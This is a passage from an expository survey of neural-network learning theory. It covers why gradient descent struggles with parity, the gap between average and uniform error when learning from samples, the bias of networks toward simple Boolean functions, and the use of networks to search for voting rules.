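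The network is in effect a computer. Some weights serve as memory, and the rest of the network is built so that each gradient update changes the memory as the emulated algorithm would. For parity, that algorithm could be Gaussian elimination. This works because the gradient for a single example reveals that example, while averaging gradients over many examples obscures the individual ones.

The batch size at which training can still emulate every learning algorithm that works from examples depends on the precision of the gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues round each entry of the gradient to about a multiple of $\rho$ and train on batches of $b$ examples. If $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$, training can emulate all of these algorithms. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, training can do no more than algorithms that use statistical queries. For $\rho = 1/1024$, emulation works for batches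 of up to 127 examples and is impossible for batches much larger than a million times $\log n$. With exact arithmetic, even full-batch gradient descent can emulate every algorithm that works from examples, but the information is then in digits that a real computer would round off, as with weights that have endless digits.

This result concerns what networks can learn, so it goes well beyond the theorems of Cybenko and Hornik, which concern only what networks can represent. But it applies to specially constructed networks, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use such a network in place of the algorithm it emulates. Their result shows that any proof that gradient methods fail on parity must restrict the initial weights, the precision or the batch size. Learning still has limits: if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient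 method of any kind can learn all efficiently computable functions.

### Small hidden subsets

Ordinary networks do learn parity if only a few inputs affect the answer. With $n = 30$ and a subset of size $k = 3$, there are 4,060 possible subsets instead of a billion, and the part of the gradient that depends on the subset can be much larger.

A case with $n = 5$ shows how the gradient distinguishes the relevant inputs from the others. Let the target be $x_1 x_2$, with bits written as ±1, and take one ReLU neuron that starts with all input weights equal to 1, no bias and output weight 1. The derivative of its output with respect to $w_i$ is $x_i$ if most of the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise. For $w_1$, the correlation of this derivative with the target is the average of $x_1 \cdot x_1 x_2 = x_2$ over all bit strings, counting those without a +1 majority as 0, which gives 3/16. For $w_3$, the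 same average of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ is −1/16. The other term of the gradient is the same for all five weights by symmetry, so one step of gradient descent raises the weights on inputs 1 and 2 above the other three by a quarter of the learning rate.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. The signal is weaker for larger subsets. For neurons of this kind, the correlation shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ for inputs in the subset and like $n^{-(k+1)/2}$ for the others. With $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, the correlations are about 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

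"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" reports experiments in which 15 kinds of network were trained to compute the parity of $k$ out of $n$ inputs, with $k$ equal to 2, 3 or 4 and $n$ equal to 10, 20 or 30. In every combination, at least a fifth of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the best possible for statistical query algorithms, though the exponent got worse for larger $n$. In most runs accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Before the rise, the weights on the right inputs had been growing without any visible effect on the error. The networks were not searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

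A flat error curve therefore does not prove that training has failed, but training for longer will not always help. Abbe and Sandon prove that noisy full gradient descent with polynomial resources learns random parities of size $k$ only if $k$ stays bounded as $n$ grows.

Finding even a small subset takes more resources than representing it. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) interpret the lower bound for sparse parities as a trade-off between resources, where more of one can make up for less of another. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, work out such a trade-off between width and precision. Once the subset is known, a width proportional to $k$ is enough. Finding it from gradients with errors of up to $\tau$ requires the initial neurons to compute on the order of $n^{k-1}\tau^2$ sufficiently different functions, up to logarithmic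 factors. For $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, this is about 10,000 if $\tau$ is close to 1 and about 100 if $\tau = 0.1$. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer whose input weights do not change when the measured gradient is zero. It suggests one reason to train a much larger network than the final rule needs.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parities of large subsets become learnable if the examples include intermediate results. Suppose the parity depends on 16 of 32 inputs. It can be computed by pairing up the 16 inputs, taking the parity of each pair, and repeating this on the results until one bit is left, which takes 15 two-bit parities. Each of the first 8 is a sparse parity with $k = 2$, so there are only 496 possible pairs of inputs to search, compared with 601,080,390 subsets of size 16.

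In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, learns parity from such examples in polynomially many updates. During training the network receives the correct results of earlier steps, but afterwards it uses its own, so errors can carry forward. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of the 15 steps fails on 0.1% of inputs, the final answer is wrong on at most 1.5%. Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided the examples include enough intermediate steps.

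Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer that outputs the intermediate bits one at a time can learn any parity in a single gradient update. This does not conflict with the two-layer minimum, because the transformer runs many times and takes its earlier outputs as input. A fixed part of the network also makes learning much easier by computing the parity of two bits from their average, so training only has to find which two bits to combine.

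Experiments show the same effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of the slopes of lines in $k$ small images, each containing one line. The network succeeded for one or two images when trained only on the final answer, but failed for three, even after 20,000 iterations. When they also supplied the slope of each line, 2,500 iterations were enough.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) train a language model by revealing part of a solution and letting the model complete it (*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*). The model has to write a chain of 16 parities, each of which depends on the one before. A random answer in the right format is correct with probability 1 in 65,536, so a model rewarded only for correct answers almost never gets feedback. When only the last step is missing, a random completion is right half the time. Amani and colleagues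 reveal less of the solution as the model improves. With 1,024 examples, a model with about a billion weights learned the task in under 700 iterations. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond the small reward for correct formatting.

All of these methods require someone who knows the intermediate results. For parity, this means knowing the hidden subset or getting labels from someone who does. When the decision rule is unknown, nobody can label its steps. A researcher can at most guess which quantities the rule is likely to use, such as the results of pairwise majority contests in an election, and supply those.

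### Flat regions instead of bad minima

Furman and colleagues prove that parity can be hard for gradient descent to learn even when there are no bad local minima, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Getting stuck in such a minimum is a common explanation for failed training, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already doubted that it explained the failure on parity.

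Tree tensor networks combine their inputs step by step along a tree. Each node applies a function that is linear in each of its inputs separately, such as a product. These networks can compute every parity, so they are as hard to learn in the worst case as ReLU networks. Yet for every target that such a network can represent, each local minimum of the average squared error is a global minimum, as long as no smaller weights give the same function. Even without this condition, there is always a path to a lower error along which the error never rises.

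The path can be extremely flat. For the parity of all $n$ inputs, Furman and colleagues examine a point where the network gives "odd" and "even" the same score of 1/2 on every input. Moving a small distance $r$ from this point lowers the error by at most a constant times $r^{n/2+1}$. For $n = 32$ and $r = 0.1$, that is a constant times $10^{-17}$. A descent path exists, but gradient descent would hardly move along it. They conjecture that other hard targets produce similar flat regions. They have not shown that training on parity passes near this point, and the theorem about minima does not carry over to ordinary networks, some of which have bad local minima.

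## Learning from samples: average accuracy and accuracy at every input

Cybenko's theorem guarantees that some network has a small uniform error, meaning it is close to the target at every input. Training uses a finite set of examples and usually minimizes the average error on them. It is often feasible to learn a target from examples to a small average error, but reaching a small uniform error can take more examples than anyone could collect. Unlike the failure of gradient descent on parity, this obstacle comes from the limited information in the examples, so it affects every training method.

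### Growing the network with the data

Halbert White, one of Hornik's co-authors, obtained the main positive result in 1990. Barron summarizes it as showing that the expected error of a network fitted to data converges to zero as the numbers of examples and neurons both go to infinity.

The network must grow with the number of examples, but not too fast. Suppose each example gives the target's value plus some random noise. A network with as many neurons as examples can fit all of them exactly, including the noise, so more examples need not improve its predictions. A network of fixed size averages out the noise but cannot come close to most targets. White used the *method of sieves*, which lets the network grow slowly. A sieve is a sequence of larger and larger sets of functions, here networks with more neurons and larger weights. For each number of examples $N$, the method picks the function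 that best fits the examples from the set allowed at that $N$. Because of density, some function in the set eventually comes close to the target, and slow growth ensures that there are enough examples to identify it.

*Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) gives a possible growth rate for the number of hidden neurons, which may grow with the number of examples $N$ but more slowly than $(N/\log N)^{1/3}$. This expression is about 5 for a thousand examples and 42 for a million. The output weights also need a cap. If the number of neurons grows only as fast as the logarithm of that cap, the cap can grow almost as fast as $\sqrt N$.

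Convergence alone does not determine how many examples are enough. For targets with a finite $C_f$, the Fourier quantity introduced earlier, Barron bounds the mean squared error of a network with $m$ neurons by a term of order $C_f^2/m$ plus a term of order $(md/N)\log N$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $N$ is the number of examples. Adding neurons reduces the first term and increases the second. With the best choice of $m$, the bound is of order $C_f\sqrt{d \log N/N}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces it roughly tenfold.

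*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) gives a more recent rate for targets that ReLU networks approximate well. For every $n$, some network with at most $n$ nonzero weights must approximate the target with a uniform error of at most $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that smaller networks are enough. From $N$ exact values of such a target, some method achieves a root mean square error of roughly $N^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+2)}$, whatever the number of input variables. For $\alpha = 4$ this is $N^{-0.4}$. Like White's theorem, the result does not limit computing time, so gradient descent may not achieve this rate.

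### The gap for uniform error

For uniform error, the same targets are much harder to learn. Suppose the approximating networks have at most $L$ layers, counting the output layer, with $L \ge 3$, and their weights stay below a fixed limit. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the uniform error the best method can guarantee falls like $N^{-\beta}$, where

$$\beta = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor L/2 \rfloor}.$$

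However large $\alpha$ is, $\beta$ stays below $1/d$. Guaranteeing an error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ samples.

Take $d = 10$, $\alpha = 4$ and $L = 4$, so that $\beta = 1/15$. To reduce the error tenfold, one needs

- 1.8 times as many weights, if one knows the target and sets them by hand,
- about 316 times as many samples, if only the root mean square error matters,
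- $10^{15}$ times as many samples for the uniform error.

Grohs and Voigtlaender use the term *theory-to-practice gap*, taken from an earlier experimental study, for the difference between what networks can approximate and what methods can learn from samples. Their bound applies to every method, including randomized ones, that relies on the target's values at sample points, no matter how long the method runs. Neither penalizing large weights nor limiting the depth removes the gap. If the depth is unlimited, $\beta$ is 0.

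Polynomials have no such gap. In one variable, $N$ points determine a polynomial of degree below $N$, just as two points determine a straight line. For smooth functions, sampling achieves the same rate as the best polynomial approximation with a comparable number of coefficients.

Average error is also subject to a limit, but a much milder one. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, show that the root mean square error cannot fall faster than $N^{-(1/2+1/d)}$, which is $N^{-0.6}$ for ten inputs. The earlier bound allowed exponents up to 1.5. With many inputs, the best guarantee is therefore close to $N^{-1/2}$, the rate at which sampling error falls in an opinion poll. They extend the result to operator learning, where each input is itself a function, such as the temperature at every point of a region. There the root mean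 square error falls no faster than $N^{-1/2}$, and no negative power of $N$ bounds the uniform error.

### A spike between the sample points

These limits arise because a small network can hide a narrow spike between the samples. Suppose a learner knows the target's values at the 11 points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and all of them are 0. The target could be 0 everywhere, but it could also be

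$$h(x) = 20\max(0, x - 0.5) - 40\max(0, x - 0.55) + 20\max(0, x - 0.6).$$

The ReLU network $h$ has three neurons. It is 0 up to $x = 0.5$, rises to 1 at 0.55, falls back to 0 at 0.6 and stays there. It is 0 at every sample, so the samples give no evidence of the spike. Guessing that there is a spike does not help, because $-h$ fits the samples equally well. At $x = 0.55$, any answer differs by at least 1 from at least one of $h$ and $-h$.

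More samples make the spike narrower but not lower. If the learner answers 0 everywhere, the errors are as follows.

| Samples | Slope of the spike | Average error | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 101 | 200 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1,001 | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 1 |

Steeper spikes require larger weights. If the target's slope is at most 20, a spike that fits between samples 0.001 apart can be at most 0.01 high. So with one input and a known limit on the slope, a moderate number of samples is enough.

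With more input variables, the same number of samples leaves larger gaps. Cubes of side 0.126 centred on a million samples in the ten-dimensional unit cube cover at most 0.1% of its volume, so nearly every point is the centre of an equally large cube that contains no sample. Grohs and colleagues use this in a short proof, in which they place a single spike at random and it misses all the samples at least half the time.

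To build a spike in $d$ dimensions, the network computes one hat-shaped function of height 1 per input. It then adds the hats, subtracts $d - 1$ and applies a ReLU. The result is positive only where all the hats are positive, which is a small region around the chosen point.

More layers allow steeper spikes, because slopes multiply from layer to layer. With weights of at most 2, a network with six hidden layers and an output layer can reach a slope of $2^7 = 128$ if each layer has one neuron. If each hidden layer has 45 neurons, the slope can reach about $10^{12}$.

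### Targets that are themselves small networks

It might seem easier to learn a target that is itself a small network of known size. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, prove that this can still take an enormous number of samples. They consider all ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, $L$ layers of up to $3d$ neurons, and weights and biases of at most $c$. Guaranteeing a uniform error of $1/1024$ takes at least

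$$2^d \cdot c^{dL} \cdot (3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples. For $d = 15$, $c = 2$ and $L = 7$, the network has only 11,116 weights and biases, but the bound is about $10^{160}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The targets that make the problem hard are 0 except for a spike at most 16 times as high as the permitted error of $1/1024$. That error is therefore not an extreme demand for these targets, even though the outputs of such networks can reach about $10^{13}$. Allowing an error of 1 instead lowers the bound only to about $10^{115}$.

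Berner and colleagues also show that a simple method comes close to the best possible guarantee when there are few input variables. It samples the target on a grid and uses the value at the centre of each cell for the whole cell. Knowing that the target is a network helps this method only because it limits how steep the target can be. For root mean square error, by contrast, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with $d$.

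These are worst-case results, meaning that for every method, some network in the class is hard to learn. Berner and colleagues leave open whether most networks are hard, but their experiments show that errors between the samples also occur when the target was not chosen to be hard to learn. In one experiment, they trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the function $\log(\sin 50x + 2) + \sin 5x$. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as high.

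Another 8,640 runs trained "student" networks on samples from "teacher" networks with random weights, 40 with one input and 40 with three. The students had up to 2,048 neurons per layer, compared with 32 for the teachers, and were trained on between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest errors were clearly higher than the average ones, and with one input they seemed to stop falling as the number of samples grew. In one case with 100 samples, the student's largest error was 0.0027 and its average error 0.00024, because the teacher's output had spikes that no sample hit. The experiments used only one or three inputs, so they do not test the exponential growth with dimension.

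### Other queries and extra knowledge

The bounds still hold when the learner chooses the sample points, even if each choice depends on the values seen so far. As long as all those values are 0, they don't help the learner choose the next point. The bounds also hold if the learner measures the target's derivatives at the same points.

A learner who could ask for the average of $h$ over an interval, with enough precision, could find the spike quickly by repeatedly halving the interval. The average is 0 between 0 and 0.5 and 0.1 between 0.5 and 1, so the spike is in the second half. Someone who can read the network's weights can find the spike immediately, since they show that $h$ bends at 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6.

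Knowledge about the target can also rule out spikes. If the target never decreases and is 0 at both 0.5 and 0.6, it must be 0 everywhere in between. For targets that a polynomial approximates well, Berner and colleagues suggest fitting the polynomial and then writing it as a network. They note that this fixes most of the weights in advance, unlike the usual practice in deep learning. Knowing only that some network approximates the target well is not enough to use this method.

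### Exact and rounded values

The constructions so far use ReLU networks, which can be exactly 0 on an interval without being 0 everywhere. Networks with the activation function tanh, a rescaled logistic sigmoid with values between −1 and 1, cannot do this. Adding a spike to a tanh network therefore also changes its output slightly away from the spike, and these changes appear in exact samples.

Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, prove that a tanh network's exact values at almost any $2P + 1$ points determine the whole function, where $P$ is the number of weights and biases. A network with 15 inputs and 11 hidden layers of 45 neurons has $P = 21{,}466$, so 42,933 values are enough to distinguish it from every network of the same architecture that computes a different function.

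In practice, however, the traces can be too small to measure. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) considers the same architecture with weights of at most 2, and assumes that the computer rounds values below $10^{-69}$ to 0. Then no method using up to $10^{71}$ samples can guarantee a uniform error below 0.49. Even if the computer keeps values down to $10^{-306}$, close to the limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $10^{13}$ samples are not enough.

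The two results are compatible because exact values can determine a function even when small errors in those values allow large errors in the recovered function. In the positive result, the bound on the uniform error is the sum of the measurement and fitting errors divided by a constant $\delta$ that can be extremely small. The result's stability guarantee also excludes degenerate weights, such as those of two identical neurons. The weights must still be found. Grohs and Trödler prove that gradient descent converges to them if it starts close enough, but their theorem does not cover other starting points.

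### Properties that must hold at every input

Many requirements on decision rules must hold for every input. A voting rule violates anonymity if swapping two voters' ballots changes the winner in even one profile, and it is open to manipulation if any voter in any profile can gain by submitting a false ranking.

Such a violation can go unnoticed in a voting network, just as a spike can in a function. With 55 voters and 5 alternatives, each one-hot encoded profile has 275 entries equal to 1. For any profile in which not all voters agree, a step neuron with weight 1 on these entries, weight 0 on all others and bias −274.5 is on only at that profile. Adding this neuron to an anonymous one-layer network, with suitable output weights, changes the winner only at that profile, so the new rule is not anonymous.

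A test on random profiles would almost certainly miss this. There are about $2.3 \times 10^{114}$ profiles, so a million random ones include the changed profile with probability about $4 \times 10^{-109}$. If we find no violations in a million random profiles, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million profiles violate the axiom, which could still be as many as about $7 \times 10^{108}$ profiles.

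Such rare violations may not matter if future elections resemble the random test profiles. They matter much more if future elections follow a different distribution, or if people can look for violations, as when a voter searches for a false ranking that would produce a result they prefer. A good test score therefore does not prove that a network satisfies an axiom, and accurate voting networks do violate axioms in practice.

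If a network's slope has a known limit, samples can prove that a property holds at every input. Suppose a network with one input must have an output of at least 0.5 everywhere, and its slope is at most 20. If the output is at least 0.51 at 1,001 points spaced 0.001 apart, it cannot fall below 0.5 between them. With 15 inputs, a grid with the same spacing has about $10^{45}$ points.

For three voters and three alternatives, one can check all 216 profiles. For larger elections, one can build the axiom into the architecture, for example by averaging the voters' encoded rankings to ensure anonymity, or try to prove from the network's weights that it holds.

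## Boolean functions of seven inputs: which rules networks produce

When many rules fit the same examples, the architecture and training method determine which one the network computes. The tendency to produce some fitting rules rather than others is called inductive bias. Researchers have measured it in the space of functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1, because this space is small enough to describe completely.

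Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a table with 128 rows, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such tables. Each table is a rule by which seven voters choose between two alternatives, 0 and 1. Majority voting is one of these rules, and letting voter 7 decide alone is another. Only 2⁸ = 256 of the rules are anonymous, because an anonymous rule can depend only on how many voters chose 1, which ranges from 0 to 7.

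Fairly small networks can represent every Boolean function of seven inputs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons is enough, as are two hidden layers of 40 neurons each. The two-layer network has 2,001 weights and biases.

### Drawing the weights at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) randomly drew the weights of the network with two layers of 40 neurons and, without training it, recorded which function it computed. They repeated this between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ times, using several Gaussian and uniform distributions for the weights.

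If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10¹⁰ draws would be about 10⁻¹⁹. In fact, some functions came up again and again. Ranked from most to least frequent, they closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function at rank $r$ has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{0.011}{r}.$$

| Most frequent functions | Share of draws under Zipf's law | Share if all functions were equally likely |
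|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 3 × 10⁻³⁷ % |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ % |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 3 × 10⁻³¹ % |
| 10¹⁹ | 50% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ % |

The last row is an extrapolation, because even 10¹⁰ draws reveal only probabilities above roughly 10⁻¹⁰, which under Zipf's law belong to about the first 10⁸ ranks. If the law holds for the whole list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and more than three quarters of draws should give a function beyond rank 10⁸. Random networks therefore produce many different functions, but only a tiny fraction of all possible ones. The choice of weight distribution had little effect on the curve.

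Valle Pérez and colleagues measure how simple a function is by writing its 128 outputs as a string, in numerical order of the inputs, and computing the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity. A compression algorithm splits the string into words, each the shortest piece that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128). The two constant functions have complexity 7 by definition. The rule "voter 7 decides" gives the string 0101…01, which splits into 0, 1 and one long repetition, so its complexity is 21.

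All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures of complexity, such as the length of a short Boolean formula for the function, gave a similar pattern.

### Why frequent functions are simple

The proposed explanation is an upper bound from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. For a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$, it states that

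$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a = 1$, each additional Lempel–Ziv word lowers the ceiling by a factor of 128.

A function that networks produce frequently always has a short description. Given the architecture and the weight distribution, one could in principle go through all settings of the weights, work out the probability of every function, and assign the shortest codewords to the most frequent ones. A standard code gives a function with probability $P$ a codeword of about $1 - \log_2 P$ bits, which is 11 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The codeword identifies the function, so the function's shortest description is at most this long, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the procedure. It follows that a function whose shortest description takes 60 bits cannot have a probability much above 2⁻⁶⁰.

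The length of the shortest description is called Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can compute it in general. Dingle and colleagues therefore replace it with a compression measure and use $a$ and $b$ to account for the difference. They also assume that the map from weights to functions is simple to describe and that there are many more weight settings than functions. The strict proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity and leaves out constants that could matter in a small system. The evidence that the formula works for seven inputs is experimental.

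The bound does not prove that networks are biased, since it would also hold if every function had probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Mingard and colleagues prove a bias in the simplest case, a single step neuron without a constant term, whose weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of input patterns for which this neuron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 127. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, for example, the four combinations of signs give 3, 1, 2 and 0 such patterns. With seven inputs, the 128 combinations of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different number.

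Only the "always 0" function never outputs 1, so it has probability 1/128, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ if all functions were equally likely. Mingard and colleagues also show that adding ReLU layers generally strengthens the tendency towards lopsided functions, at least for infinitely wide networks. Other forms of simplicity matter too. Among the single neuron's functions that output 1 for exactly half of the 128 input combinations, the seven most frequent each copy one of the seven inputs, so as voting rules they are the seven dictatorships.

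### Where the bound is loose

The bound prevents complex functions from being frequent but allows simple functions to be rare. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) expect it to be close for most random draws but loose for many individual functions, and they explain why in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. A function's probability can be far below the bound only if all the weight settings that produce the function have unusually short descriptions, and few settings do. Functions at least $\Delta$ bits below the bound therefore account for at most about $2^{1-\Delta}$ of all draws, again ignoring constants, which is 0.2% for $\Delta = 10$.

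These rare functions have simple patterns that the particular system is not good at generating. Parity may be one such function. It can be described in one sentence, but it is as complex as a function can be by measures based on how often changing one input changes the output. So networks may not often produce a rule even if it has a short description in words.

### Changing the bias through the initial weights

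A preference for simple functions should help when the target is simple, but the experiments with ReLU networks could not establish that it does. The bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the weight distribution, so some other property might have caused their good generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore used ten-layer tanh networks, whose bias they could change by varying the scale $\sigma_w$ of the Gaussian distribution of initial weights from 1 to 8. At large scales these networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and their bias towards simple functions weakens.

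The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 rows of the truth table until they got every one right, and then tested on the other 64. Training used a variant of stochastic gradient descent that shows the network more of the examples it has been getting wrong. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given 64 rows, and one picked at random from these would be wrong on about half of the remaining rows.

On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ made clearly fewer errors than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. When the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ erred, they typically found a function simpler than the target, while those with $\sigma_w = 8$ tended to find one that was too complex. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, every learner, including both kinds of network, has the same error on unseen rows as random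 guessing.

The networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ did badly even though they still had a strong bias toward simple functions, the simplest of which Mingard and colleagues estimate were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. This is roughly what they found for $\sigma_w = 1$. If the probability instead falls only like $2^{-0.8K}$, functions of complexity 120 are together $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as functions of complexity 20, although each one is far less likely.

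Training data then rule out functions that disagree with them. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so after training its probability should be roughly proportional to

$$P(f)\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting them all. It can still be a more likely result than the target if random weights produce it much more than a thousand times as often. Mingard and colleagues used an approximate version of this formula to predict how complex the functions found by training would be, and the predictions matched the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$.

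They also tested whether a large space of functions is harmful by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the target's complexity, the error rose steadily for a learner that picks at random among functions that fit the training data, but barely changed for the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$. These networks could represent all 2¹²⁸ functions, but this did little harm because they hardly ever produced the complex ones.

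Larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and objects (CIFAR-10) also generalized worse when the initial weights were larger. But the spaces of possible functions for those networks are far too big to analyze as completely.

### What training adds

The formula above treats training as if it drew random weights until the network fitted the data. Gradient descent does not work like this, and researchers disagree about how much the difference matters.

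In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each task and counted how often each labelling of the test examples came up. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same labelling. The two probabilities correlated strongly for several architectures, data sets and variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main source of the inductive bias is the map from weights to functions, and that the optimizer and batch size have smaller effects.

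This evidence is limited because the tasks had only two classes and the probabilities under random weights came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a similar comparison with seven inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement, but much worse agreement when they assumed a smaller spread of weights. They trained on 118 of the 128 rows, so only 1,024 functions fit the training data. They also found that trained weights varied much less than the random weights in their calculations, and suggested that gradient descent might favour better solutions than random sampling does.

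Other experiments found a large difference between trained networks and randomly sampled ones that fit the same data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review them in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that networks generalize because good solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the data. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified up to 32 training examples correctly, and found that such networks generalized worse than trained ones. Making the networks wider improved the results of gradient descent but not of random sampling. Yang and colleagues, however, used larger data sets and a different method, and found that typical solutions often did as well as trained ones or better.

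Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. Drawing random weights until a network fits hundreds of images is infeasible, so they used an algorithm from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves randomly through the settings and is pushed away from combinations it has already visited often. The strength of the push required shows how common each combination is. To make this manageable, they restricted each weight to +1 or −1. The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights, on images from ten classes.

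| Data set | Training examples | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap shrinks as the data grow, and it did so in most of their other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues take this as a likely resolution of the conflict. But the gap is still large at 600 examples, and on MNIST it shrinks only in percentage points. Random weights make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. (With small batches instead of full gradient descent, this ratio does fall, from 1.6 to 1.4.)

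The network's shape also affects whether random weights that fit the data generalize. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that such weights fail to generalize when the network is wide compared with its depth, although gradient descent succeeds. When the network is deep compared with its width, random weights generalize too.

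Random weights therefore give a useful first approximation of what training finds in small problems, but they can't replace training. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues wrote that gradient descent probably lets networks learn useful features of the data, and that much of the progress of large language models probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

### Which rules a search is likely to visit

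A network with 64 hidden neurons can represent a typical Boolean function of seven inputs, but by Zipf's law, random weights produce that function with a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. A computer that tried a billion random networks a second would need more than 10²³ years to find it.

Training can reach such a function if someone supplies its table. Valle Pérez and colleagues' training method nearly always fit the examples, even for complex targets. But a researcher searching for an unknown rule has no table and can only state conditions that the rule should meet, which usually leave many rules open. If the only condition is that an alternative wins when all seven voters choose it, two rows of the table are fixed and 2¹²⁶ rules remain, including majority voting and all seven dictatorships. If training behaves at all like random sampling, it will return simple rules such as these far more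 often than their share of the remaining rules would suggest.

The network's bias helps if the rule one wants is simple for the network. But if many training runs lead to similar rules, the reason may be this bias rather than any special merit of the rules.

Repeating the search with new random weights from the same distribution does not remove this bias, but changing the distribution can move the search to another part of the function space. In one of Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the networks had to fit 100 of the 128 rows, and about 270 million functions fit those rows. In 10,000 samples, all the solutions found with $\sigma_w = 1$ had a complexity of at most about 70, while all those found with $\sigma_w = 8$ had a complexity of at least that.

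## Voting rules: imitating known rules and searching for new ones

Voting is the most developed example of using neural networks to search for decision rules. Researchers first trained networks to imitate known voting rules from examples. More recently, they have trained networks without examples, rewarding them only for satisfying properties that a good rule should have. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite the theorems of Cybenko and Hornik to argue that such a search can reach every part of the space of voting rules.

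### Networks that ignore the order of the voters

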